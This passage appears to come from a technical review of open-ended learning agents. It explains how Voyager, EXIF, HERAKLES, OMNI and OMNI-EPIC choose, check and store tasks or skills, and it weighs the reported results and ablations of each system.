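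Once GPT-4 has named a task, Voyager prompts it to write a JavaScript function to carry it out. The function can call ready-made commands such as mineBlock, craftItem and killMob, so GPT-4 doesn't have to steer the character step by step. Voyager runs the function and collects the game's messages and any errors. When one program failed to make an iron chestplate, the message showed that it needed seven more iron ingots. Another program tried to craft an "acacia axe". The error showed that the game has no such item, and GPT-4 rewrote the code to make an ordinary wooden axe from acacia planks.

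A separate GPT-4 call then acts as a critic. It receives the task and the character's final state, and returns a verdict, with advice if the attempt failed. The critic has to infer what happened from that final state. One example in its prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the character has killed a zombie, although the flesh could have come from an earlier fight. The critic also sometimes missed a success because it did not recognise spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

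If the program passes the critic's check, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and Voyager stores the program under this list. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice, and Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match that advice and the latest feedback. In a test on 309 samples, the relevant program was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

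If the critic rejects the attempt, GPT-4 tries again with a prompt that includes the old code, the errors and the critic's advice. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the task to its list of failures and asks for a different task, though GPT-4 may propose the same one again later.

### Where the pressure comes from

GPT-4's weights stay the same throughout. Voyager stores what it learns as text outside the model, in its saved programs and its lists of completed and failed tasks. It looks for new things because its designers instruct it to in the prompt, and no part of the system rewards GPT-4 for a good choice.

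Wang and colleagues call this an "in-context form of novelty search" and cite DIAYN as an example of novelty search. Such algorithms score a behaviour by how much it differs from others, and "in-context" means that the search happens through the prompt. Voyager also seeks new behaviour, but it never calculates how new a task is, whereas DIAYN computes a numerical reward. Instead, GPT-4 reads what the character has already done and responds to a request for something different, which has no upper limit, unlike DIAYN's reward.

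The goal sentence alone would not have been enough. Wang and colleagues gave several other GPT-4 agents much the same instruction, to explore the world and get as many items as possible. ReAct, which alternates between written reasoning and action, collected between two and four kinds of item per run. Reflexion, which adds written reflection on its mistakes, collected five. Voyager did better because it turned the broad goal into one manageable task at a time and checked each task before moving on.

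### What Voyager achieved in 2023

In three runs of 160 prompting iterations each, Voyager produced 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. This was 3.3 times the average for AutoGPT, which splits a large goal into smaller ones and was the best of the comparison agents. Wang and colleagues also measured how quickly each agent climbed Minecraft's technology tree, in which each level of tool lets the agent gather the materials for the next. The table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

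| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | never (0 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | never (0 of 3) |
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

The paper's best-known figure, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, comes from dividing AutoGPT's average of 92 by Voyager's 6. AutoGPT's three runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 72) that another three might have given a very different ratio. The large gap is still believable because Voyager was quick every time. Voyager made diamond tools in only one run, which is little evidence of how reliably it could make them.

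The setting also made Voyager's task easier. Its character kept its inventory when it died, and GPT-4 did not have to recognise objects or press keys because it used ready-made commands. For that reason, Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen.

### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. In one ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of task with a random one, and the number of items Voyager obtained fell by 93%, from about 63 to about 4. The random curriculum drew on 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained, so every task was possible in principle, but it could assign a diamond sword before the character had any wood. The result therefore shows how much the order of tasks matters, but leaves open whether something other than a language model could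 have found a good order.

The Voyager paper also tested a hand-written curriculum, which did worse than GPT-4's. But its ten steps led to mining a diamond, so it was a poor match for a test that counted how many different items the agent obtained.

Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%. Without a verdict, Voyager ran four rounds on every task even if the first had succeeded, and at that rate 160 iterations cover only 40 tasks. Some of the loss must have come from these unnecessary rounds. The drop is still a fair measure of the critic's value, since part of the critic's function is to determine when Voyager moves on.

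Voyager's results also depended heavily on the model that wrote its code, and much of its skill was already in GPT-4 before the library held any programs. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, although GPT-4 chose the tasks and judged the results in both versions.

### What the library added

Wang and colleagues tested the library separately by emptying the character's inventory, moving the character to a new world and giving Voyager four tasks it had not faced before. GPT-4 broke each task into steps. The table again gives average iterations and successful runs, with a limit of 50 iterations.

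| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, so the library mainly saved time. It saved between 6 iterations, for the lava bucket, and 17, for the diamond pickaxe, not counting the iterations spent building the library. If building it took 160 iterations, Voyager would need to do about 15 tasks like these to save as many.

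The library made a bigger difference in long explorations. Without it, Voyager's discoveries tended to level off in the later stages. The technology tree shows a similar pattern. Voyager reached wooden and stone tools at about the same speed with or without the library, but it reached iron tools sooner with it. This makes sense because a late task depends on many earlier ones, and an agent with no library has to write the code for all of them again.

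Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, which then succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts instead of none, so stored programs can evidently help a different agent. But Voyager did far better without the library than AutoGPT did with it, which suggests that the rest of Voyager's design, including the critic, contributed more than the library did.

### Tasks that the game does not allow

GPT-4 sometimes generated impossible tasks for Voyager, such as making a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game. This was a reasonable mistake for a model that had learned about Minecraft from text, because the game had copper ingots and had swords made of wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond. The code GPT-4 wrote contained similar mistakes, such as using cobblestone as fuel. Voyager could waste up to four rounds on an impossible task before giving up.

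Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, argue that such errors are likely whenever a model proposes tasks before it has explored. Their system, EXIF, starts with exploration. An agent called Alice explores without a specific task, then writes an instruction that describes what happened. A second model, Bob, trains on the instructions and the matching actions. Alice uses Bob's failures to decide where to explore next.

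Yang and colleagues tested both orders in a simulated online shop and in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Exploring first produced valid training examples 85% of the time in the shop and 70% in Crafter, compared with less than 30% when the model proposed tasks first. A valid example needed a feasible instruction and actions that matched it, so the invalid examples include failed attempts at possible tasks as well as impossible ones like the copper sword.

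The better examples also improved Bob's performance. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played Bob, it went from completing 9 of Crafter's 22 tasks to 15, the same number as the much larger GPT-4o, which played Alice. It completed only 10 when Alice proposed tasks first, and 11 when Alice explored first but received no information about Bob's failures. In the shop, Bob's average score rose from 23.2 to 52.6, though it still bought exactly the right product only 12.4% of the time.

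Exploring first has its own drawback, because Alice can describe only what has already happened. A wandering agent is unlikely to make a diamond sword by accident, whereas GPT-4 had learned from its training text that diamond swords exist and roughly how to make one. Feedback from Bob's failures partly makes up for this. By the third round in Crafter, that feedback was directing Alice toward the materials for iron tools.

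### Training the skill instead of storing it

A program enters Voyager's library after one success, and using it does not make it more reliable. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose skills improve with practice. When the agent plays Crafter, a language model picks a subgoal, such as collecting wood, and a much smaller neural network carries it out through basic moves.

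At the start, the language model can choose only single moves. When the language model and the small network together achieve a larger goal, the network trains on the whole sequence of moves, labelled with that goal. Carta and colleagues call this compiling the skill. With enough practice, the network can make a wood pickaxe in response to one instruction, and the language model can use that instruction as a step toward something harder. A separate estimator predicts how likely the network is to achieve each goal from the current situation, and the language model's options are mostly goals with a good chance of success. Every goal keeps a small chance of appearing, because a skill that never appeared would get no practice.

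Over 250,000 steps, the methods Carta and colleagues compared with HERAKLES learned the easy goals sooner but then stalled, while HERAKLES kept improving. After training to collect one piece of wood, HERAKLES did so 92% of the time and collected four pieces 91% of the time. A version in which the language model controlled every basic move succeeded 80% of the time with one piece and 7% with four. HERAKLES made a wood sword, which it had never practised, in 40% of attempts, and a wood pickaxe, which it had practised, in only 47%. Both figures varied widely between training runs.

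HERAKLES is closer than Voyager to the playroom agent of Barto and colleagues because its weights change with practice and it tracks how reliable each skill is. Unlike Voyager, which stores its skills as programs, HERAKLES has to spend computing time practising old skills to retain them. It learns to master goals but cannot invent them. People supplied the 17 goals used in training and the test for achieving each one.

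### Whether agents reuse what they store

An agent with a library may do better for reasons unrelated to the library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked this for two mathematics systems whose designers had reported higher accuracy. LEGO-Prover proves theorems and had saved more than 20,000 lemmas, or small proven results, for later use. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched its released solutions and found only one lemma that appeared word for word in two proofs. TroVE, which saves Python functions, used a stored function in a correct answer three times in 3,201 questions, twice to test whether a number was prime.

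They then stopped TroVE from using its library but let it make the same number of attempts. Its accuracy rose in three of the four areas of mathematics they tested. They concluded that the original gains probably came from making several attempts and taking a majority vote, and in LEGO-Prover's case from correcting failed proofs.

A lemma might still be useful as a model to imitate. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) looked for partial copying in new runs of LEGO-Prover and found that it did adapt lemmas, but generally each for only one problem. They also found that each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler prover with no library. Using GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of problems and the simpler prover solved 23.1%. When both used the same amount of computation, the figures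 were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

These results don't transfer directly to Voyager. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions were too varied to offer many chances for reuse. Minecraft offers plenty, because most tools begin with the same wood and crafting table. Voyager's published programs build on one another. For example, the program for smelting iron calls craftFurnace and the one for fishing calls craftFishingRod, neither of which is a ready-made command. Voyager's comparison with and without the library also isolates the library's effect better than LEGO-Prover's, because the rest of the agent stayed the same.

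Still, Wang and colleagues did not count how often Voyager reused its programs, and some of the programs look too narrow to be of much use. Although Voyager is prompted to write generic code, the published examples include a program that smelts exactly five pieces of raw iron and another that mines ten blocks of cobbled deepslate below a certain depth.

### Skills written as notes

By 2026 many agents stored skills as written notes, sometimes with scripts attached, and opened them when they seemed relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 practical tasks in fields such as finance, science and software to compare notes by human experts with notes by the models themselves. Automatic tests determined whether the agent had succeeded. In one condition, an agent looked at the task and wrote notes without solving it, and a fresh copy of the agent then attempted the task with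 those notes.

Compared with having no notes, human-written notes raised the success rate of three leading agents by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, but notes the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes didn't open the notes, and that some notes contained errors stated with confidence.

The test somewhat favoured the human notes, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that were much easier with the notes. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the test was also limited because the agents wrote their notes for a task they had just seen and used them straight away, whereas a standing library has to work for tasks nobody has seen yet.

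Other tests found smaller effects, but simply writing notes never helped nearly as much as using human-written ones. In *OpenSkill* (2026), notes written in a single pass lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.6 points and raised GPT-5.2's by 7.2, while human notes raised both scores by 19 points or more. Failure to open the notes does not fully explain these results. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, agents using models other than Phi-4 loaded their own notes in 97.7% of episodes but rarely became more accurate.

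Unlike most of these agents, Voyager runs a program and checks the result before storing it. The 2026 results suggest that this check matters a great deal. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent test its notes, study the record of each attempt and revise the notes, with a second agent reviewing every revision. The success rate on 83 SkillsBench tasks reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written notes and 54.5% for SkillEvolver, an earlier method that also revises notes after trying them. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled notes from verified records of earlier attempts. On AppWorld, a set of everyday app tasks, these notes raised one measure of GPT-6 Luna's success from 50.3% to 72.8% at its lowest reasoning effort.

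A library that works well when small may also become harder to use as it grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with the SkillsBench notes and a collection of 34,000 others. Performance fell substantially when the agents had to choose which notes to load, and fell again when irrelevant notes were mixed with useful ones. Voyager's 96.5% retrieval accuracy was measured on a far smaller library that covered only one game.

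Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why testing matters in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They asked six models to improve expert notes over thirty rounds without telling them whether the changes helped. Success on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after the first round and by 14.6 after the last. To see what was lost, they had each model write ten sets of notes on the same topics without seeing the expert's version. The rewritten notes kept 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten sets, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the missing expert knowledge recovered most of the lost performance.

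On this account, notes are valuable mainly when they contain something the model would not have written by itself. That fits Voyager's results on unseen tasks. GPT-4 knew Minecraft well enough to rewrite most of the programs in a new world, so Voyager could usually manage without its library. But GPT-4's memory did not include the results of its own mistakes, such as the error message about the acacia axe. A stored program that already includes the corrections saves GPT-4 from repeating those mistakes.

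## OMNI: learning progress filtered by a language model's sense of interest

Voyager lets GPT-4 choose tasks and never measures how well its character is learning. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) chooses tasks using both a learning-progress formula and a language model. The formula identifies tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. The language model then identifies the boring ones among them, and OMNI almost entirely removes these from practice. OMNI calls the language model a model of interestingness because it is prompted to judge which tasks people would find new and worth learning.

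### Learnable tasks that nobody needs

Zhang and colleagues designed OMNI because learning progress alone selects too many tasks. An agent that can collect one piece of coal can soon learn to collect two, then three. Each amount is a separate task with its own success rate, and the agent makes real progress while learning it. A curriculum based only on learning progress therefore has no built-in preference for making an iron pickaxe over collecting a ninth piece of coal. Because of Goodhart's law, Zhang and colleagues did not expect a better formula to solve the problem.

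They built the problem into their main test, which used Crafter. Fifteen tasks each require the agent to do a different thing once, such as collect wood, place a table or make an iron sword. Another 90 require it to repeat one of these things, for example by collecting eight pieces of coal. Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), who reproduced the experiment in *Syllabus*, describe a further 1,024 tasks that the agent can never complete. These stand in for the many tasks beyond a beginner's reach in any large environment. The agent sees a small image of the game and an encoding of its current task, which it has up to 300 time steps to finish before it receives another.

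If tasks were drawn at random from the whole list of 1,129, the agent would spend about 1.3% of its attempts on the fifteen distinct tasks.

### Computing learning progress

The calculation comes from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), in which Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained a Minecraft agent to fetch any of 107 items on request. Many earlier curricula favoured tasks with a middling success rate, on the theory that these are neither too easy nor too hard. Kanitscheider and colleagues objected that a middling rate can mean the agent has nothing left to learn. If it starts in a jungle only 20% of the time, it can collect jungle planks at most 20% of the time, however skilled it becomes. They therefore measured whether the success rate was changing.

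Changes in success rate are hard to measure because the rate is noisy. Two measurements taken close together differ mostly by chance, while measurements taken far apart miss recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues used two running averages, and Zhang and colleagues added a correction for random success. The calculation for each task has five steps.

1. Correct for random success. If an agent that acts at random completes the task at a rate r, a measured success rate p becomes (p − r) / (1 − r). When r is 40%, a measured rate of 40% becomes 0 and a rate of 70% becomes 0.5.
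2. Update a fast average of the corrected rates. Each new measurement moves it a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest value.
3. Update a slow average in the same way, using the fast average as its input. It follows the same path with a delay.
4. Reweight both averages with the function f(p) = (1 − k)p / (p + k(1 − 2p)), where k is 0.1. This stretches differences between low success rates and compresses differences between high ones.
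5. Take the absolute difference, |f(fast) − f(slow)|. This is the learning progress.

The reweighting favors progress on new skills over improvement on skills the agent already performs fairly reliably. An increase in success rate from 10% to 20% moves f from 0.50 to 0.69, whereas an increase from 60% to 70% moves it only from 0.93 to 0.95. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many things at least occasionally, and they counted an item as learned once the agent obtained it more than 5% of the time.

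Reweighting also makes the measure respond sooner. Suppose an agent that has always failed at a task suddenly starts succeeding half the time and stays at that rate. Suppose also that random actions never succeed and that each measurement moves each average a tenth of the way toward its latest input.

| Measurements since the change | Fast average | Slow average | Plain difference | Learning progress after reweighting |
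|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.026 | 0.109 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.326 | 0.151 | 0.174 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.439 | 0.318 | 0.122 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The reweighted version peaks at the third measurement, while the plain difference peaks at the ninth and tenth, when the agent has been succeeding for some time. By the fiftieth, the reweighted version is almost zero because the agent's success rate has stopped changing, even though the agent still fails half the time. The jungle planks would drop out of the curriculum in the same way.

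Finally, Kanitscheider and colleagues convert these scores into the probability of practising each task. They standardise the scores and pass them through an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top, which prevents one or two tasks from taking up most of the practice. About 90% of the practice goes to roughly the top-scoring fifth of tasks.

In their Minecraft experiment, an agent that practised items at random learned 17 of the 107, while one trained with the full method learned 82. Learning progress accounts for only part of that gain. A bonus for collecting any item raised the total from 17 to 43, and restricting the bonus to items the agent had not yet mastered raised it to about 70. Adding the learning-progress curriculum brought it to 82. Each figure comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. The researchers say runs varied little.

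The measure is based on past progress, so it works only if past progress predicts future progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue formally in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that it can. They define progress as finding a shorter description of some data, and prove that expected future progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. But past progress gives no basis for choosing between two tasks at which the agent has always failed, even if it is close to learning one and has no chance of learning the other.

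### Why forgetting counts as progress

The formula takes an absolute difference, so a task scores as highly when the agent is getting worse at it as when it is getting better. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried counting only improvements. The agent trained this way learned 79 items at its best, almost as many as with the absolute difference, but it repeatedly forgot a large share of them and had to learn them again.

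In their explanation, an agent that has already learned to mine underground happens to improve at collecting saplings. The curriculum then assigns saplings more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface and improves at other surface tasks, which the curriculum also assigns more often. Meanwhile, its mining skills decay, and a measure that ignores declines does nothing to stop this. The absolute difference counts declines too, so the curriculum assigns mining tasks again as the agent gets worse at them, and this occasional practice was enough to preserve the skill.

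People seem to behave similarly. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) cites an experiment in which exploratory responses made up 5% of people's choices while a task was stable, rose to 40% within three or four trials of an unannounced change, then slowly fell back. In another study it cites, learning progress with absolute values explained people's behaviour on arithmetic problems significantly better than learning progress without them.

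There is also evidence that learning progress guides human choices. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, found signs of this when adults could choose freely between activities. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 children guess where cartoon characters were hiding. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and they tended to choose ones that were newer to them or offered more learning progress. The influence of novelty gives some support to OMNI's premise that progress alone is not enough, and it fits White's original view that effectance seeks new effects.

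### How the filter works

OMNI's filter depends on what the agent can already do. OMNI sorts the tasks by success rate and starts with the one the agent does best. It then prompts GPT-3 to identify which other tasks would be boring for someone who is good at that one, sets those aside, and moves on to the next-best task that remains. An agent that reliably collects one piece of coal would have little reason to practise collecting five, but making an iron pickaxe would still be new to it.

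OMNI then multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001 and leaves the other weights alone. Suppose that all 105 possible Crafter tasks show equal learning progress and that the impossible ones have no weight. Without the filter, the fifteen interesting tasks receive

15 / (15 + 90) = 14% of the practice

and with it they receive

15 / (15 + 90 × 0.001) = 99%

A boring task would need about a thousand times the weight of an interesting one to get the same amount of practice.

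Because the multiplier is so small, mislabelling an interesting task as boring does much more harm than the reverse. If GPT-3 labels one of the 90 boring tasks as interesting, that task takes up about 6% of the practice and the agent loses little. If it labels one of the 15 interesting tasks as boring, the agent will attempt that task about once in 14,000 draws. A later round of judgements could correct the error, and practice on related tasks might teach the skill anyway.

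*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that excluded too many tasks. Its agents played Craftax, a larger game based on Crafter, in practice levels written by a language model. A hand-written rule withheld each task until the agent had succeeded at its prerequisites at least 30% of the time. In the first round of runs, agents entered the gnomish mines at most 20% of the time, so the rule excluded 27 of the game's 67 achievements as practice targets. None of three runs with these prerequisites passed the researchers' thresholds on four skills from the deeper levels, while all three runs with randomly shuffled prerequisites did.

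### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

In Crafter, the agent learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks when it practised tasks at random, 9 with learning progress alone and 14 with OMNI. Learning progress helped mainly by stopping the agent from wasting time on impossible tasks. OMNI added 5 more by using GPT-3's judgements to remove repetitive tasks from practice.

Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking in BabyAI, with OMNI ahead of both random practice and learning progress alone. BabyAI is a simple grid world where an agent follows written instructions about objects and doors.

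The researchers also replaced GPT-3 with an oracle, a set of rules they wrote by hand to sort the tasks according to their own definition of boring. OMNI with GPT-3 performed nearly as well as the version with the oracle, which suggests that GPT-3 made few damaging mistakes.

### Who decided what was boring

Zhang and colleagues decided which fifteen tasks were interesting and created the boring ones by asking for larger amounts. The examples in GPT-3's prompt also showed what kinds of task to treat as boring. The Crafter result is therefore good evidence that GPT-3 could apply the researchers' definition and that doing so made training more efficient, but weak evidence that GPT-3 knew what people find interesting.

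Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler way to judge which tasks were too close to ones the agent had already learned. They used a formula that compared sentence embeddings, much as Voyager does to retrieve programs. It matched GPT-3 in the main test, which makes sense because each boring task in that test was an interesting task with a different number in it.

GPT-3 did better than the embeddings when the boring tasks were compounds of existing tasks. A compound can be worded in a new way without requiring a new skill, so recognising it as boring takes some understanding of the instruction. This result is the paper's best evidence that the language model contributes something a similarity measure does not.

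Renamed tasks caused more trouble. GPT-3 at first misjudged synonyms such as "gather wood" and "collect wood", and the oracle also counted them as interesting. The oracle reflects only the cases its designers had in mind, so a model that matches it may still judge poorly on a list of tasks made in another way.

Agreement is harder to reach when nobody has fixed the answers in advance. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes an attempt to have a model predict which of a large set of generated tasks people would find surprising. The model's predictions did not consistently match the researchers' views, so the researchers chose the tasks by hand. Crowd workers did not help much either, since they marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising. Surprise and interest are different judgements, but both depend on what a person already knows and expects.

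Sullivan and colleagues tested the method independently. Their versions of OMNI and learning progress reproduced the original code's results on Crafter. They then tried a simpler rule that weights each task by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The weight is 0.25 for a task at which the agent succeeds half the time and zero for one at which it always succeeds or always fails. Kanitscheider and colleagues had argued against this kind of rule, since the jungle planks would keep a weight of 0.16 forever. On Crafter, however, it performed significantly better than learning progress, and adding OMNI's filter did not improve it further.

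That finding weakens the case for the filter, though the two teams measured different things. Sullivan and colleagues averaged success over all 105 possible tasks, including 90 that the filter is meant to ignore. Zhang and colleagues' headline figures count only the other 15, and an agent could improve on those without raising the wider average. But the filter was also supposed to reserve practice for tasks that teach something new, and if those skills had carried over to the repetitive tasks, the wider average should have risen too. Collecting eight pieces of coal includes collecting one, so practice on the repetitive tasks may have been less wasteful than it seems.

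Sullivan and colleagues could not try OMNI in their other three environments because each task there was a numbered level or map, and a language model cannot tell from a number whether a level or map is interesting. Learning progress did no better than random choice in two of these environments. In the third, the dungeon game NetHack, it sped up early learning but led to a lower final score.

### Tasks that GPT-4 invents

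Crafter and BabyAI have fixed lists of tasks, so an agent that learns everything on the list runs out of tasks. For AI2-THOR, a three-dimensional simulation of household rooms, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent tasks that should be learnable and interesting given what the agent could already do, and write code to check whether the agent had succeeded. GPT-4 could still propose only tasks that the simulated rooms allowed. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, has a language model write the environments too.

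GPT-4 has more influence here than GPT-3 had in Crafter because its code determines what counts as completing a task, whereas GPT-3 could only make a task rarer. A faulty success check could reward the agent for something other than the task described. The agent's rising success rate would then count as learning progress, even though it was getting better at the wrong thing.

Measuring learning progress also takes a lot of computation when the supply of tasks is endless. In Crafter, Sullivan and colleagues repeatedly ran the agent on every possible task to update the averages, which would be impractical for thousands of tasks. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes an agent that uses its own language model to predict its learning progress. The agent learns how goals relate in meaning, so it can use progress on one goal to estimate progress on similar ones. With a curriculum based on these predictions,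 it mastered every goal in a large set.

### When a boring task is worth practising

OMNI judges how interesting a task is given what the agent can already do. A dull task can still be worth practising if it helps with other tasks. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) points out that practising one task can immediately improve performance on others and make them easier to learn later. Learning progress on the practised task includes neither effect, and according to the paper, OMNI's judgements do not model them either.

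Before training starts, their method has a language model estimate how much learning each task would help with each other task. A task's downstream value depends on the strongest chain of links from it to the tasks that matter. If each link has a strength of 0.8, a task two steps away from the target contributes at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the target's importance. The priority for practice is then, in simplified form,

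learning progress × (the task's own importance + α × its downstream value)

where α sets how much the future counts. This replaces OMNI's choice between 1 and 0.001 with a graded score. In a separate calculation, the language model also identifies which existing skills suggest that the agent is ready for a task it has never completed, which helps with the blind spot of a measure that looks backward.

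Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, first with one target goal at a time. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agents had these average success rates over five runs.

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the agent learned faster with the language model's estimates. An agent that practised only the target task failed at all four targets.

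The wood target shows that the value of practicing a task depends on the goal. The successful curriculum spent much of its early practice on collecting smaller amounts of wood, which is boring by OMNI's definition. If an agent can already collect one piece, learning to collect 32 adds almost nothing to its range of skills, but it is the obvious step towards collecting 64.

The advantage was much smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. The agent learned somewhat faster at first but finished at about the same level as with learning progress alone. A second type of agent, which could use its behaviour for one goal while pursuing another, ended with an average success rate of 31.3% with the estimates and 25.5% without them. Knowing which skills lead to others is more useful to an agent that can reuse those skills directly.

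Such knowledge can also come from sources other than a language model. Zhu and colleagues' curriculum uses hand-written rules together with the game's recipes and the dependencies between its achievements. In three runs, an agent using it reached an average Craftax score of 46.7, compared with 41.9 for the same agent without a curriculum. Published scores for a system with a curriculum written by a language model are 45.9 with an 80-billion-parameter model and 48.6 with a 235-billion-parameter model. When a game's rules are available, a programmer can write down much of what a language model would contribute. Using a language model avoids repeating that work for each new environment.

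### What the policy is rewarded for

OMNI rewards its policy only for completing the assigned task, so the agent gets no more reward for making an iron pickaxe than for collecting a ninth piece of coal. It also gets no reward for improving.

Unlike OMNI's policy, the Minecraft agent of Kanitscheider and colleagues received an intrinsic reward for extending its abilities. Besides the reward for fetching the requested item, it got a bonus for collecting any item it could not yet reliably obtain on request. The bonus halved each time it collected the same item in an episode, and ended once the agent's success rate for that item passed 10%. Training with this bonus could build a tendency to try new things into the policy itself. In OMNI, any such tendency has to come from the sequence of tasks the policy receives.

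The experiments with the oracle and the sentence embeddings show that the filter is separate from the policy's reward, because Zhang and colleagues could replace GPT-3 with a set of rules or a similarity formula without changing that reward. If they removed the filter from a trained system, the agent would keep all its skills and work as hard for a ninth piece of coal as for an iron pickaxe.

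## OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2: the model also writes the worlds or scores the attempts

OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2 give language models more control over an agent's training than OMNI did in Crafter. In OMNI-EPIC, language models write the code for each practice world, including the reward. SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, trains on scores that a language model gives to videos of its attempts. In both systems, the language model's judgement changes the weights of the agent that practises.

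### How OMNI-EPIC makes a task

In *OMNI-EPIC* (EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code"), Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated R2D2 robot that can move forwards or backwards, turn, jump or do nothing. It can push objects but cannot pick them up. Each cycle has six steps.

1. The program picks a random task from its archive and retrieves the five learned tasks and five failed tasks most similar to it. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code.
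2. Claude 3 Opus reads these examples and describes a new task. Its prompt asks for something the robot could learn with its current skills, and that is also novel, useful to people or surprising.
3. Claude 3 Opus turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code defines the objects, how they move, the reward, when an episode ends and a separate test for success. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
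4. GPT-4o compares the new task with its ten nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is not interesting.
5. A neural network practises the task for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts from a copy of the policy for the most similar task already learned.
6. If the robot passes the success test, the task joins the archive as learned. If not, a language model revises the world or the reward and the robot tries again. A task that still defeats it joins the archive as a failure.

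Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks so that each new task builds on old ones. The check in step 4 is necessary because the proposer gets only a small part of the archive and may repeat a task from the rest.

Unlike OMNI, OMNI-EPIC has no formula for learning progress. Claude 3 Opus has to infer from the examples of success and failure what the robot is ready for.

### What the loop produced

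Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations without any training, assuming that the robot learned every task, to see how varied the tasks would become. The three tasks that started the archive had no moving objects. Later ones included moving platforms, a goalkeeper that tracks the ball, and a restaurant where the robot sets and clears tables while customers come and go. The researchers plotted the tasks on a grid by their embeddings and counted the occupied cells. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more cells than either a version without the archive or one without any request for interesting tasks. This is good evidence that the models could keep writing varied tasks, but the run did not test whether a robot would learn them.

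Five shorter runs included real training. In the run the paper describes in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, Claude proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles.

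The researchers then changed what the proposer received, showing one run for each change.

| Change | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No mention of learnability in the prompt | 0 |

Without the failed tasks, Claude kept proposing tasks like the ones the robot had already failed. The zero in the last row is harder to interpret because the altered prompt, unlike the standard one, also asked for rich environments with many different objects, which may also have made the tasks harder.

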